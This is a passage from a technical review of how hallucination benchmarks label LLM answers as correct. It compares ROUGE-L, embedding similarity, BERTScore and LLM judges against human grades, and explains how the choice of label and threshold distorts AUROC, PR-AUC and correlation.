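| FiD, trained on the dataset | 46.6% | 53.9% | 54.5% |
| Llama 2, instruction-following | 0.6% | 9.8% | 59.3% |

FiD's F1 and recall are nearly equal because its answers contain few extra words. Llama 2's recall is six times its F1, so FiD scores higher on F1 and Llama 2 scores higher on recall. The recall figures don't prove that Llama 2 answered more questions correctly, since longer answers are more likely to include the right words.

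Kuhn and colleagues introduced their 0.3 rule for OPT, a family of pre-trained models that they used without tuning for conversation. On trivia questions with references of one or two words, the rule leaves room for answers of five to eleven words, which was probably enough for most right answers. Chat models need more words, and asking them to be brief doesn't reliably help. *The Illusion of Progress* asked the chat version of Mistral-7B to answer TriviaQA questions "as briefly as possible", and ROUGE-L at 0.3 labelled 29.0% of its answers correct. Adding five sample questions with short answers to the prompt raised this to 53.8%. The share that a model judge labelled correct rose only from 64.8% to 69.7%, so most of the improvement under ROUGE-L came from the form of the answers. Even with the samples, ROUGE-L's figure was about 16 points below the judge's.

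## Embedding similarity

Embedding similarity compares vectors instead of words, so it can give an answer credit even when it shares no words with the reference. Exact match and ROUGE-L give no credit for such a pair, for example "Britain" and "the British Empire". One common version of embedding similarity turns each text into a single vector, while the other, BERTScore, compares the vectors of individual tokens.

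### One vector per text

A sentence encoder is a neural network that turns a text into a fixed number of values. Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, describe the usual design:

1. The encoder splits the text into tokens and passes them through BERT or RoBERTa, two pre-trained language models that read the whole text at once.
2. The language model returns one vector per token, which also reflects the surrounding words.
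3. The encoder averages the token vectors into one vector for the whole text.

The benchmark does this for the reference answer and the model's answer, then computes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, u and v:

cosine similarity = (u · v) ÷ (|u| × |v|).

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |u| is the length of u. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine is 24 ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles.

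Plain BERT vectors work poorly for this purpose, so Reimers and Gurevych trained the network further on natural language inference (NLI) data, about a million sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence implies the other, contradicts it or does neither. The rank correlation between the cosines and human similarity ratings averaged 0.77 for their large RoBERTa version and 0.55 for plain BERT vectors. This is good evidence that the encoder puts sentence pairs in a sensible order, but it doesn't support any particular threshold, because rank correlation depends only on the order.

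Chen and colleagues use an encoder of this type, nli-roberta-large, and label an answer correct if its cosine similarity to the reference is above 0.9, which means an angle of less than about 26 degrees. The encoder is now old, and Sentence Transformers' page for a sibling model, nli-bert-large, marks it as deprecated because its embeddings are of low quality. The same may well be true of nli-roberta-large.

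(The "SentBERTScore" beside the worked examples in *INSIDE* is not this similarity. It measures disagreement among the model's own samples, so it is a detector score.)

### BERTScore

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, keep the token vectors separate instead of averaging them. The measure pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text:

- recall = the average, over the tokens of the reference, of the highest cosine similarity with any token of the answer
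- precision = the average, over the tokens of the answer, of the highest cosine similarity with any token of the reference

F1 combines precision and recall as it does for ROUGE-L. Suppose the two tokens of a reference have best-match similarities of 0.9 and 0.7, and the three tokens of the answer have 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. Recall is then 0.8, precision is 0.7 and F1 is about 0.75. Extra words still lower precision, as in ROUGE-L, but each one gets partial credit instead of none.

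The name "BERTScore" covers several measures, because the user chooses the language model, which of its layers supplies the vectors, and whether rare words get more weight than common ones. The scores can also be raw or rescaled. Zhang and colleagues noticed that raw scores fall in a narrow range, so they estimated a baseline b by averaging the scores of a million random sentence pairs. The rescaled score is (raw score − b) ÷ (1 − b). If b were 0.8, a raw score of 0.8 would become 0 and a raw score of 0.96 would become 0.8, so a threshold of 0.8 would be much stricter for rescaled scores than for raw ones.

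### Right answers in other words

Zhang and colleagues give an example with the reference "people like foreign cars". "Consumers prefer imported cars" means nearly the same, while "people like visiting places abroad" does not. ROUGE-L gives the first 0.25 and the second 0.44, so a threshold of 0.3 rejects the paraphrase and accepts the other sentence. A measure that treats "imported" as close to "foreign" could classify both correctly.

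In *Evaluation of Semantic Answer Similarity Metrics*, Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus (2022) report scores for two pairs of short answers from NQ-open. The two answers in each pair have no words in common. The last column gives scores from a cross-encoder, a network that reads both texts together and outputs a similarity score without making a separate vector for each.

| Reference and answer | Human verdict | Cosine, one vector per text | BERTScore, plain BERT | BERTScore, model trained on similarity | Cross-encoder |
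|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Football League / the NFL | right | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Amma / Luke | wrong | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.01 |

Every measure scores the right answer higher than the wrong one. But a cosine threshold would label both correctly only if it were between 0.21 and 0.50. A threshold of 0.9 would reject "the NFL", as exact match does.

### Wrong answers on the right topic

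A wrong answer often has the same subject and form as the right one. Two recent studies suggest that newer encoders still don't reliably distinguish the two, although neither study tested short answers against short references.

Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, asked 36 models to describe people, software projects and other subjects in about 150 words. A model judge checked whether each description contained at least one specific, correct fact that wasn't in the question. The average similarity to the reference text was 0.88 for descriptions that passed and 0.80 for those that failed, but the two groups overlapped too much for any threshold to separate them. Some of the worst errors were entirely invented biographies of researchers with common names, which can still be close to the reference if they describe the right field.

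In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) compared answers with source documents instead of reference answers, setting the threshold to catch about 95% of hallucinations. On Natural Questions, where Sinha created wrong answers by swapping in answers to other questions, a score that combined embedding similarity with two other checks flagged no faithful answers. On HaluEval, where ChatGPT wrote the wrong answers to sound plausible, embedding similarity flagged every faithful answer. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, a larger and newer encoder, did no better. GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, flagged only 7% of faithful answers but caught only 67% of hallucinations. At that catch rate, embedding similarity would still have flagged about 78% of faithful answers.

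A wrong answer has more text to resemble in a long document than in a short reference, so these error rates don't carry over directly to question-answering benchmarks. The swapped answers are still a useful warning that an encoder can perform very well on off-topic wrong answers and fail on the kind that models actually give.

#### Names

Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus looked at answers that people had judged right but the cross-encoder had scored very low. The largest group involved names, places and synonyms. For example, "Randall Flagg" and "Walter Padick" are the same character in *The Dark Tower*, but nothing in the wording shows this, so the encoder would need to have learned it already.

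An encoder can also give a high similarity score to answers that differ in meaning. In the SQuAD data, the cross-encoder scored seven pairs above 0.5 although people had judged them different. The two answers in each pair either shared a string or could often appear in the same context. Different names don't always get high scores, though. "Amma" and "Luke" scored low. Training on about 40,000 pairs of names improved the one-vector encoder's agreement with people only slightly.

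#### Dates and numbers

Only the exact value is right for a number or a date, but an encoder may score nearby values as similar. Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus found that the cross-encoder and BERTScore both disagreed with human labels on amounts, dates and years. The cross-encoder gave "11" and "eleven" a score of 0.09 in one order and 0.89 in the other. Cosine similarity can't have this fault because it doesn't depend on the order.

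They then trained the one-vector encoder on pairs that taught it to accept "eleven" for "11" and reject neighboring numbers. With their hand-made labels, the results stayed the same or got worse. Numbers probably aren't the main source of error, because leaving out answers that contain them raised the encoder's agreement with people only slightly on SQuAD and not at all on NQ-open. Comparing numbers as values, as recommended under exact match, is simpler than relying on an encoder to separate 23 episodes from 24.

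#### Negation

There is less evidence on negation. Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus do not list it as an error category, perhaps because short factual answers rarely contain a "not". Encoders trained on NLI have seen many contradictory sentence pairs, which might help. But the classifier used in that training received both vectors and their difference, so it could learn to recognise a contradiction without lowering the cosine similarity. "It was Paris" and "It was not Paris" may therefore still have similar embeddings. Anyone whose models answer in full sentences should test a few such pairs before trusting the labels.

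#### A short reference and a full sentence

Because the one-vector measure uses averaging, it has trouble when the answer is much longer than the reference. In the earlier example, the reference was "1813" and the answer was a correct 12-word sentence about *Pride and Prejudice*. The reference vector represents only the date, while the answer vector also represents the title, the author and the publication, which have no counterpart in the reference. BERTScore's precision has the same problem, but its recall can still be high because the answer contains the date.

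Santilli and colleagues told their models to answer in a single brief but complete sentence, so they had many such pairs. They found that the best threshold depended heavily on how wordy the answers were. Embedding similarity therefore doesn't remove ROUGE-L's length problem.

### Why a threshold doesn't carry over

A cosine similarity of 0.9 can mean different things for different encoders because each network learns its own arrangement of vectors. Two encoders can rank the same pairs identically while one gives scores from 0.2 to 0.9 and the other from 0.7 to 0.95. This is why Zhang and colleagues calculate a separate baseline for each language and model. The choice of layer within a model also matters. In *Semantic Answer Similarity for Evaluating Question Answering Models*, Risch, Möller and colleagues (2021) got their best BERTScore results from the last layer of a model trained on similarity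 ratings, but from the first two layers of plain BERT.

The threshold also depends on the dataset. In Sinha's test, answers that looked more like hallucinations got higher combined scores, and the threshold needed to catch about 95% of hallucinations was 0.474 on Natural Questions but 0.060 on HaluEval. A threshold of 0.474 would have missed most of the hallucinations in HaluEval, since their average score was 0.332.

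Santilli and colleagues tried thresholds of both 0.4 and 0.9 for nli-roberta-large. They warn that a badly chosen threshold can give nearly every answer the same label. For BERTScore they used 0.8 because the resulting labels agreed best with their human raters. This is better than copying a threshold from an earlier paper, but the raters had graded 450 answers from a single model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on three datasets. Santilli and colleagues then applied the same threshold to three other models and to a fourth dataset, SQuAD, for which they had no human grades.

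Tuning a threshold on each dataset can also go wrong. Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, tested a version of BERTScore that compares a response with its source text. They chose the threshold that best matched the human labels on each dataset. On two sets of dialogue responses, the chosen threshold labelled every response a hallucination, and it appeared to work only because hallucinations were so common. A researcher who tunes a threshold should therefore check how many answers fall in each class as well as the overall agreement.

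Chen and colleagues accept only cosines greater than the threshold, while Wang and colleagues also accept BERTScores equal to it. This choice matters for ROUGE-L but makes little difference here, because embedding scores vary almost continuously and few answers score exactly at the threshold.

### Stricter or more lenient than word overlap

Embedding similarity is meant to forgive differences in wording, but it can still be stricter than ROUGE-L, depending on the thresholds. ROUGE-L above 0.3 accepts any answer that shares one word with the reference, as long as the two have no more than six words in total. A cosine above 0.9 requires the two texts as a whole to be close, which can be much harder to meet. In Li and Shi's test, even the descriptions that passed averaged only 0.88, so a threshold of 0.9 would have rejected many of them.

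An embedding similarity threshold of 0.9 might also explain why Chen and colleagues mark "britain" correct and "in the small intestine" incorrect, the opposite of the ROUGE-L labels. This is a guess, because the paper doesn't report the cosine similarities.

Embedding similarity isn't always more accurate than word overlap. Risch and colleagues compared both with human labels, using pairs of human answers from SQuAD and pairs of reference and model answers from NQ-open. When the two answers shared no words, the embedding measure that represents each answer as one vector correlated much better with the labels than ROUGE-L did on SQuAD (a rank correlation of 0.30 against 0.04), but only slightly better on NQ-open (0.15 against 0.12). When the answers shared some words, ROUGE-L correlated slightly better on NQ-open (0.33 against 0.30). The NQ-open results are more relevant to hallucination detection,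 because a benchmark also compares a model's answer with a reference.

Computing time is a smaller consideration. On a computer with 8 GB of memory, Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus needed about 10 seconds to score the 3,559 NQ-open pairs by word overlap, two minutes with one vector per text, three with BERTScore and ten with the cross-encoder. The one-vector measure also lets evaluators store the reference vectors and reuse them for every model tested.

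### Adding the question

Neither version of embedding similarity normally uses the question, so neither accounts for "electors" being a complete answer when the question already mentions princes. A simple fix would be to put the question in front of both texts before encoding them, but the shared text would probably raise the similarity of wrong answers as well as right ones, narrowing the gap between their scores, and the threshold would have to be reset.

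Bulian and colleagues instead trained a BERT model, called BEM, to predict whether two answers are equivalent. It takes the question, the reference and the answer together as input, rather than computing a cosine between two vectors. *CFMatch* (2024) summarises the rules behind its training labels. The answer must contain all the relevant information in the reference, given the question, so it can leave out a word that the question supplies. It also must not add anything misleading or excessive.

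BEM assessed question-answering systems significantly better than word overlap or the other similarity measures that Bulian and colleagues tried. But its training examples all came from SQuAD, where systems copy short phrases from a passage. Researchers who want to use BEM on a chat model's full-sentence answers should first check it on a sample of them.

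## How well each measure agrees with human judges

To find out how often a correctness measure is wrong, researchers compare its labels with human labels on a sample of answers. The simplest comparison is the share of labels that match, but this share can be high by chance. If 90% of a model's answers are wrong, a measure that labels every answer "hallucinated" agrees with people 90% of the time.

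Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two labellers would match if they labelled at random but each kept their own proportion of each label. In the example, it is 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9, the same as the observed agreement, so kappa is 0. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and negative for agreement worse than chance.

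Kappa doesn't show whether a measure mostly rejects right answers or accepts wrong ones. It also depends on the share of wrong answers in the sample, which makes values from different studies hard to compare. If two people only reach a kappa of 0.8 with each other, 0.75 is close to the best one can expect from a measure.

### One-sentence answers from Qwen

Santilli and colleagues had people grade 450 answers, drawn equally from TriviaQA, NQ-Open and SimpleQA, another set of short factual questions. Four people graded each answer. They were told to decide whether it meant the same as the reference, given the question, without using their own knowledge or looking anything up. Extra detail was acceptable unless it introduced a contradiction.

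A model judge and AlignScore had the highest kappas. The judge was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, with the prompt Farquhar and colleagues wrote for GPT-4. AlignScore is a RoBERTa model trained to score how well one text agrees with another, on data from seven tasks, including natural language inference, fact verification and paraphrasing. It needs no prompt and is far smaller than the judge. AlignScore's agreement with people also stayed high at thresholds other than the 0.5 that Santilli and colleagues used.

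ROUGE-L recall with a threshold of 1 came third, as one might expect for full-sentence answers. ROUGE-L F1 and the one-vector embedding measure depended heavily on the threshold, and the best value differed between datasets. With a bad threshold, some measures agreed with people no better than chance. BERTScore had an advantage because Santilli and colleagues chose its threshold using the same human labels they scored it against.

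The judge had some advantages as well. It followed nearly the same rule as the human graders, who also compared meanings and ignored outside facts, and it came from the same model family as the answers.

### 200 answers from Mistral

*The Illusion of Progress* reports a smaller study of 200 answers that Mistral-7B gave to NQ-Open questions. Three volunteers, recruited from the researchers' friends and acquaintances, graded each answer as correct, incorrect or a refusal. The researchers counted refusals as incorrect, then compared the human consensus with ROUGE-L at a threshold of 0.3 and with GPT-4o-mini as a judge. In the table, precision is the share of answers flagged as hallucinations that people considered wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the measure flagged. The counts in the last two rows were calculated from the published figures.

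| | Model judge | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.736 | 0.401 |
| Recall | 0.957 | 0.957 |
| F1 | 0.832 | 0.565 |
| Kappa | 0.723 | 0.142 |
| Wrong answers caught | 67 of 70 | 67 of 70 |
| Right answers rejected | 24 of 130 | 100 of 130 |

ROUGE-L labelled 167 of the 200 answers hallucinated, while people considered only 70 wrong. The two agreed on 67 wrong answers and 30 right ones, or 48.5% of the sample. Agreement expected by chance is 0.835 × 0.35 + 0.165 × 0.65, or about 0.40, so kappa for ROUGE-L is about 0.14.

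Nearly all of ROUGE-L's errors are therefore wrong rejections, as its length penalty would lead one to expect. (The paper's discussion of the study twice credits ROUGE with high precision and faults it for missing hallucinations. Its own table shows the opposite, and its abstract agrees with the table.)

It isn't clear how the researchers chose the 200 answers. The main text describes a random selection with a "balanced representation" of cases where ROUGE-L and the judge conflict, while the appendix describes a set made up of such conflicts. The appendix can't be right, because if the two measures disagreed on every answer, exactly one of them would catch each hallucination and their recalls would add up to 1, not 1.91. Based on the counts, the measures disagreed on between 76 and 130 of the 200 answers.

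The sample also differs from the full dataset: the judge accepted 54.5% of the sampled answers, but only 39.0% of all Mistral's NQ-Open answers, or 35.8% when the prompt included example questions. The sample probably contains too many right answers, especially ones that ROUGE-L rejects. It is good evidence of the direction of ROUGE-L's errors, but the 0.401 does not estimate ROUGE-L's precision on ordinary data.

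The three volunteers reached a kappa of 0.799 with each other, so the judge came fairly close to human agreement. They used guidelines from *Judging the Judges* (2024), in which three people graded 1,200 answers and agreed far more closely. Those graders' average agreement with the majority vote was 0.96 on Scott's pi, a statistic similar to kappa. Counting each grader's own vote in the majority raises that figure, and the Mistral sample was probably harder because it included so many disputed cases.

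### Word overlap against embeddings

*The Illusion of Progress* also compares several measures on all the answers from three datasets, using the judge's labels instead of human ones. AUROC here shows how well each measure's scores separate the answers the judge accepted from those it rejected, not how well a hallucination detector works. UniEval, in the last column, is a set of trained evaluation models, and the paper uses the one for factual consistency.

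| Answers | ROUGE | BERTScore | UniEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, no sample questions | 0.878 | 0.769 | 0.830 |
| Mistral, no sample questions | 0.825 | 0.730 | 0.706 |
| Llama 3.1, five sample questions | 0.921 | 0.848 | 0.933 |
| Mistral, five sample questions | 0.878 | 0.770 | 0.801 |

ROUGE had a higher AUROC than BERTScore in all four cases. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a badly chosen one can't explain the gap. ROUGE's AUROC of 0.825 for Mistral also suggests that its poor kappa in the human study was due in large part to the threshold of 0.3. ROUGE ranked the answers reasonably well, but the threshold was too high for wordy ones.

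The judge that produced these labels rejected 24 correct answers in the human study. If it tends to reject the same correct answers as ROUGE, the table makes ROUGE look more accurate than it is.

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) compares correctness measures with human labels. One annotator graded 900 answers, which Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B had given to the same 300 questions from TriviaQA, HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions). With the best threshold for each model's answers, agreement with the annotator reached an average kappa of 0.433 for ROUGE-L and 0.429 for BERTScore. When the researchers chose thresholds on two thirds of the answers and tested them on the rest, both measures averaged about 0.40.

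The best ROUGE-L thresholds were between 0.03 and 0.07, far below the usual 0.3 or 0.5, because the prompts didn't ask for short answers and many answers were about 100 tokens long. At such low thresholds, ROUGE-L's errors shift from mostly wrong rejections to mostly wrong acceptances. On the Llama answers, it wrongly accepted 70 and wrongly rejected 15. BERTScore's best thresholds were 0.84 and 0.85, and its errors were more evenly divided between the two types.

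Comparing token vectors instead of words, as BERTScore does, brings no clear gain on short factual questions and does worse against the judge's labels. A likely reason is that a right answer usually repeats a name or number from the reference, which word overlap picks up. BERTScore also gives partial credit to a wrong name or number of the same kind. There is less evidence on the one-vector measure, because only one of these three studies, by Santilli and colleagues, compared it with human judgments. That study used the old nli-roberta-large encoder, and a newer one might do better.

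One good result is not enough reason to trust a measure. UniEval had the best score in the table above, 0.933, but Kulkarni and colleagues found that it averaged no better than chance on five sets of human-labelled dialogue responses and answers. Their source-based version of BERTScore ranged from below chance on one dialogue set to 0.83 on a question-answering set. These figures are areas under the precision-recall curve, with 0.50 as chance.

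GPT-4 was more consistent as a judge. Its F1, averaged over the two classes and weighted by their size, ranged from 0.66 to 0.84, compared with 0.50 to 0.56 for guessing. But it scored lower than Critic, a small classifier trained on dialogue, on two of the three dialogue sets from the Begin benchmark.

### The rule in the judge's prompt

A judge's labels depend on how its prompt defines a hallucination. Suppose the reference is "Paris" and the answer adds something true about the city. Under a strict rule, the answer is a hallucination because the reference doesn't support the addition, but under a factual rule it is correct. Valjakka and colleagues gave both rules to seven judges and compared the labels with those of their annotator, who followed the factual rule and could search the web. The table shows kappa for five of the judges, first with the strict prompt and then with the factual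 one.

| Judge | Llama-3-8B answers | Gemma-2-9B answers | Mistral-7B answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.306 → 0.779 | 0.240 → 0.766 | 0.021 → 0.619 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.530 → 0.756 | 0.498 → 0.770 | 0.194 → 0.626 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.712 → 0.764 | 0.740 → 0.764 | 0.693 → 0.706 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.313 → 0.483 | 0.376 → 0.607 | 0.213 → 0.428 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.370 → 0.303 | 0.227 → 0.470 | 0.278 → 0.218 |

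With the strict prompt, GPT-5.4 rejected 144 of the 147 Mistral answers that the annotator considered right. On all three sets of answers, it agreed with the annotator less than ROUGE-L did at its best threshold. The cause was GPT-5.4's literal application of the rule it had been given, which it followed more literally than Claude Opus 4.7 did, rather than a lack of ability. When the researchers removed the additional details from a set of answers, the share of right answers rejected under the strict prompt fell from 52.9% to 23.2%.

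The factual prompt was also longer and included a decision tree, so Valjakka and colleagues tested the rule and the format separately with GPT-5-mini. With the factual rule, kappa was 0.714 for a short prompt and 0.739 for the long one. With the strict rule, it was 0.409 for a short prompt and 0.305 for one with a decision tree. Most of the gain therefore came from the factual rule, which is one sentence in the short prompt: "Information absent from the reference is not a hallucination if it is true."

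Published benchmarks don't always include such a sentence. Bhatnagar and colleagues told GPT-4o to accept an answer only if it matched the reference "without introducing incorrect, conflicting, or extra information". Taken literally, this instruction would reject the sentence about *Pride and Prejudice* because it names Jane Austen. They report no comparison with human labels, so it is hard to know how literally GPT-4o applied the instruction.

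A similar problem affects models trained on natural language inference. Valjakka and colleagues used one of them, based on Google's T5, to test whether the reference implied the answer, with a threshold of 0.5. A reference such as "1813" doesn't imply that Jane Austen wrote anything, so the model rejected almost every answer, right or wrong, and its kappa was never above 0.053. They didn't test AlignScore. Its good result in the Qwen study came from answers of one short sentence, so it needs checking before use on longer answers.

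Human graders also follow different rules in different studies, which is another reason not to compare kappas across them. Valjakka and colleagues' annotator had to reject the answer "Paris, founded in 1887" because the date is false. The graders in the Qwen study couldn't look up the date and would probably have accepted the answer, since the reference doesn't include a founding date. *The Illusion of Progress* counts a plain "I am not sure" as incorrect, while Valjakka and colleagues don't count it as a hallucination.

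### Choice of model, sampling and length

Small judges can fail even with a good prompt, and a handful of invented examples is a poor test of a judge. All seven judges passed six simple test cases, including a right answer with a true addition and one with a false addition. But on the real Mistral answers, Llama-3-8B accepted 117 of the 153 wrong ones.

It is unclear from Valjakka and colleagues' results whether judges favour answers from their own model. Gemma-2-9B agreed with the annotator best on its own answers, with a kappa of 0.623, but several unrelated judges also agreed best on Gemma's answers, which may have been easier to grade. Llama-3-8B agreed with the annotator less on its own answers than on Gemma's.

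The same judge can also give different labels on different days. GPT-5-mini labelled the 900 answers twice with the same factual prompt. On the Llama answers, its errors fell from 36 to 28 out of 300 and its kappa rose from 0.756 to 0.811. On the other two sets, kappa changed by less than 0.01. Averaging over several judges or runs can reduce this variation.

LLM judges disagree with the annotator more often on longer answers. The three best judges, GPT-5.4, GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.7, disagreed on 4 to 5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, but on 18 to 19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. A long answer contains more claims that the reference doesn't cover, so the judge probably has to rely more on its own knowledge.

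Another 258 answers had hit the length limit and broken off. On these, the three judges' kappas were between 0.53 and 0.58, while a second human annotator reached 0.75 with the first. On complete answers, the judges reached about 0.80 and the second annotator 0.83. For short, complete answers, a strong judge with the right prompt therefore agrees with a human annotator nearly as well as a second person does. The answers all came from models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and errors by stronger models may be harder to spot.

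### Errors that a judge shares with a detector

A judge's mistakes distort a benchmark more when the detector makes the same ones. Santilli and colleagues warn that this is likely when one language model serves as both the judge and part of the detector. Semantic entropy, for example, needs a model to decide which sampled answers mean the same thing. If that model treated "23 episodes" and "24 episodes" as equivalent, it would group samples of both together, and the detector would report low uncertainty. As the judge, the same model would accept "23 episodes" when the reference answer is "24 episodes". The benchmark would then reward the detector for reporting low uncertainty about a wrong answer.

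Santilli and colleagues expect the effect to be limited because judges make fairly few errors. They also suggest that vocabulary or writing style could influence both a judge and a detector that asks the model to state its confidence in words, even if the judge and detector use different models.

A detector trained on a judge's labels can also learn the judge's errors. Bhatnagar and colleagues used GPT-4o's labels both to train their detector and to test it. If GPT-4o tends to reject right answers that contain extra detail, the detector can learn to flag such answers, and the test will count those flags as correct. Semantic entropy, which they compared with their detector, isn't trained on these labels and can't gain in this way. Human labels for part of the test set would show how much of the detector's lead over semantic entropy remains.

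### How studies of 2026 checked their judges

Several other papers from 2026 compared their judges with people, mostly on tasks other than short factual questions. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) is a benchmark of hallucinations in computer code. In *HALP*, Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026) predict hallucinations in models that answer questions about images. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) uses a judge for three labelling tasks, including separating refusals from invented answers. *FACTUM* (2026) and *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) both deal with false citations.

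| Work | Labels checked | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Refusing the Impossible* | 138 | 94% | 0.91 |
| Kogilathota and colleagues | 200 | 97% | – |
| *Relational Linearity*, refusal or invention | 200 | 100% | 1 |
| *Relational Linearity*, the two other tasks | – | 83.3% and 85.8% | 0.75 and 0.74 |
| *FACTUM* | 100 | – | 0.68 |
| *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations* | 521 | 80.4% | 0.67 |

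*Refusing the Impossible* reports one of the highest kappas. The researchers first labelled the responses without seeing the judge's verdicts, then re-examined every case where they and the judge disagreed but none where they agreed, which could only raise the kappa. The perfect score in *Relational Linearity* is for telling a refusal from an invented answer, which is much easier than deciding whether an answer is true.

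Kogilathota and colleagues report only raw agreement. About 11% of their models' answers were hallucinated, so a judge that never flagged anything would have agreed with people on about 89% of answers. If the checked sample had the same proportions, 97% agreement would correspond to a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of about 0.85, which is still good. But there were six disagreements, and the sample would have contained only about 22 hallucinated answers.

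The two human assessors in *FACTUM* reached a kappa of only 0.71 with each other, so 0.68 is not as weak as it looks beside these figures. *FACTUM* also reports that the judge's labels varied by less than 1.5% across several sampling temperatures. This shows that the judge is consistent, but it could still be repeating the same mistakes.

*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations* has the lowest kappa, 0.67, but the most useful check, because the researchers tested whether the judge's errors affected their conclusions. The judge was harsher than the human annotator. For example, it rejected a preprint's identifier when the reference had the published version, where the annotator saw a partial match. Replacing the judge's 521 labels with human ones changed the overall accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. String matching had already settled 94.1% of all the fields, and the models ranked the same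 on those fields alone. In a hallucination benchmark that takes every label from a judge, the same kappa could distort the results much more.

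## AUROC, precision-recall area and correlation as summary statistics

AUROC and PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, require right-or-wrong labels, so researchers using ROUGE-L or embedding similarity need a threshold to convert the scores to labels. A correlation coefficient can relate the detector score directly to the raw correctness score without a threshold, though researchers can also compute it from labels.

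AUROC uses only the order of the detector scores, whereas Pearson correlation measures how well a straight line fits the data. Ielanskyi and colleagues treat AUROC as a rank correlation between uncertainty and error. They use rank statistics because these don't assume that the risk of error rises linearly with the detector score.

### When fewer answers count as correct

A stricter correctness measure can greatly reduce the share of answers labelled correct. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Mistral answered NQ-Open questions without sample questions in its prompt. The model judge labelled 39.0% of these answers correct, but only 7.8% had a ROUGE-L score above 0.3.

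A hypothetical detector shows the effect of the change in class share alone. Suppose its scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation in each class, and hallucinated answers score one standard deviation higher on average.

| Share labelled correct | AUROC | PR-AUC | PR-AUC of random scores | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
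| 39% | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 7.8% | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

The detector separates the classes equally well in all three rows, but only AUROC stays the same. The difference between a random hallucinated answer's score and a random correct answer's score has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of √2. It is positive with probability 0.76, however many answers each class contains.

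AUROC gets noisier as one class shrinks. NQ-Open has 3,610 questions, so an accuracy of 7.8% means only about 280 correct answers. For the invented detector, the standard error of AUROC would rise from about 0.008 to about 0.015, enough to hide a small difference between two detectors.

AUROC also stays the same only if the scores within each class keep the same distribution. A stricter measure relabels particular answers, often the wordy ones, which moves their detector scores into the other class. This can change AUROC a lot. When exact match relabelled "electors", the AUROC of perplexity fell from 0.67 to 0.25 on five cases.

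Percentage changes in AUROC are hard to interpret because random guessing scores 0.5, not 0. *HIDE and Seek* (Chatterjee, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025) reports that its detector improves AUROC by about 29% on average over the best rival that needs only one generated answer. An improvement of that size from 0.60 would give 0.77, which nearly triples the margin over chance, from 0.10 to 0.27.

#### Precision-recall area

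PR-AUC is computed from a list of answers sorted from the highest detector score to the lowest. At each point in the list, precision is the share of answers so far that are hallucinated, and recall is the share of all hallucinated answers found so far. PR-AUC averages precision over all levels of recall. With random scores, precision stays close to the overall share of hallucinated answers, so the chance-level PR-AUC rises when a stricter correctness measure labels more answers hallucinated.

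PR-AUC can hide a bad detector. Perplexity ranks the five cases in the order "the hand", Welch, MacArthur, Red Wings, "electors". With ROUGE-L labels, the hallucinated answers are in places 1, 3 and 4, where precision is 1, 2/3 and 3/4, so the average is 0.81. Exact match also labels the fifth answer as hallucinated. Precision there is 4/5, which brings the average to 0.80. PR-AUC hardly changes, although AUROC falls to well below chance.

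PR-AUC can also make a small change look large. *The Illusion of Progress* reports bigger gaps between ROUGE-L and judge labels with PR-AUC than with AUROC. For semantic entropy on Mistral's TriviaQA answers, without sample questions in the prompt, PR-AUC was 0.808 with ROUGE-L labels and 0.510 with judge labels. The paper calls this a 58.3% drop, dividing the difference by the smaller number. But ROUGE-L labelled 71.0% of these answers hallucinated and the judge labelled 35.2%, so the chance level, which equals that share, fell by more than the PR-AUC did. Semantic entropy's lead over chance rose from about 0.10 to 0.16, while its AUROC barely changed, from 0.726 to 0.707.

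Subtracting the chance level from the precision-recall area and dividing by one minus the chance level reduces the dependence on class share but doesn't remove it. For the invented detector, the rescaled value still rises from about 0.5 in the first row of the table to about 0.6 in the last.

Some of the PR-AUC values in *The Illusion of Progress* can't be right as labelled. The paper treats hallucinations as the class to detect, and it reports 0.664 for perplexity with Mistral on NQ-Open under ROUGE-L labels, where the chance level is 0.92. Even the worst possible detector, which would rank every correct answer above every hallucinated one, would get about 0.78. The researchers may have switched the class or the sign of the score for perplexity.

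None of the paper's AUROC or PR-AUC values is below 0.5, even where the chance level for PR-AUC is 0.29. This may be because the code replaced any value below 0.5 with 1 minus that value. If so, some detectors with a high AUROC tended to rate correct answers as more likely to be hallucinated than incorrect ones. Perplexity on Mistral may be one of them, because its scores tended to fall as answers got longer, while ROUGE-L marks long answers as incorrect.

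#### Correlation with labels

Pearson correlation is the covariance of two quantities divided by the product of their standard deviations. Let p be the share of correct answers and d the gap between the two classes' average detector scores, measured in standard deviations within a class. If hallucinated answers count as 1 and correct ones as 0, and both classes have the same spread, then

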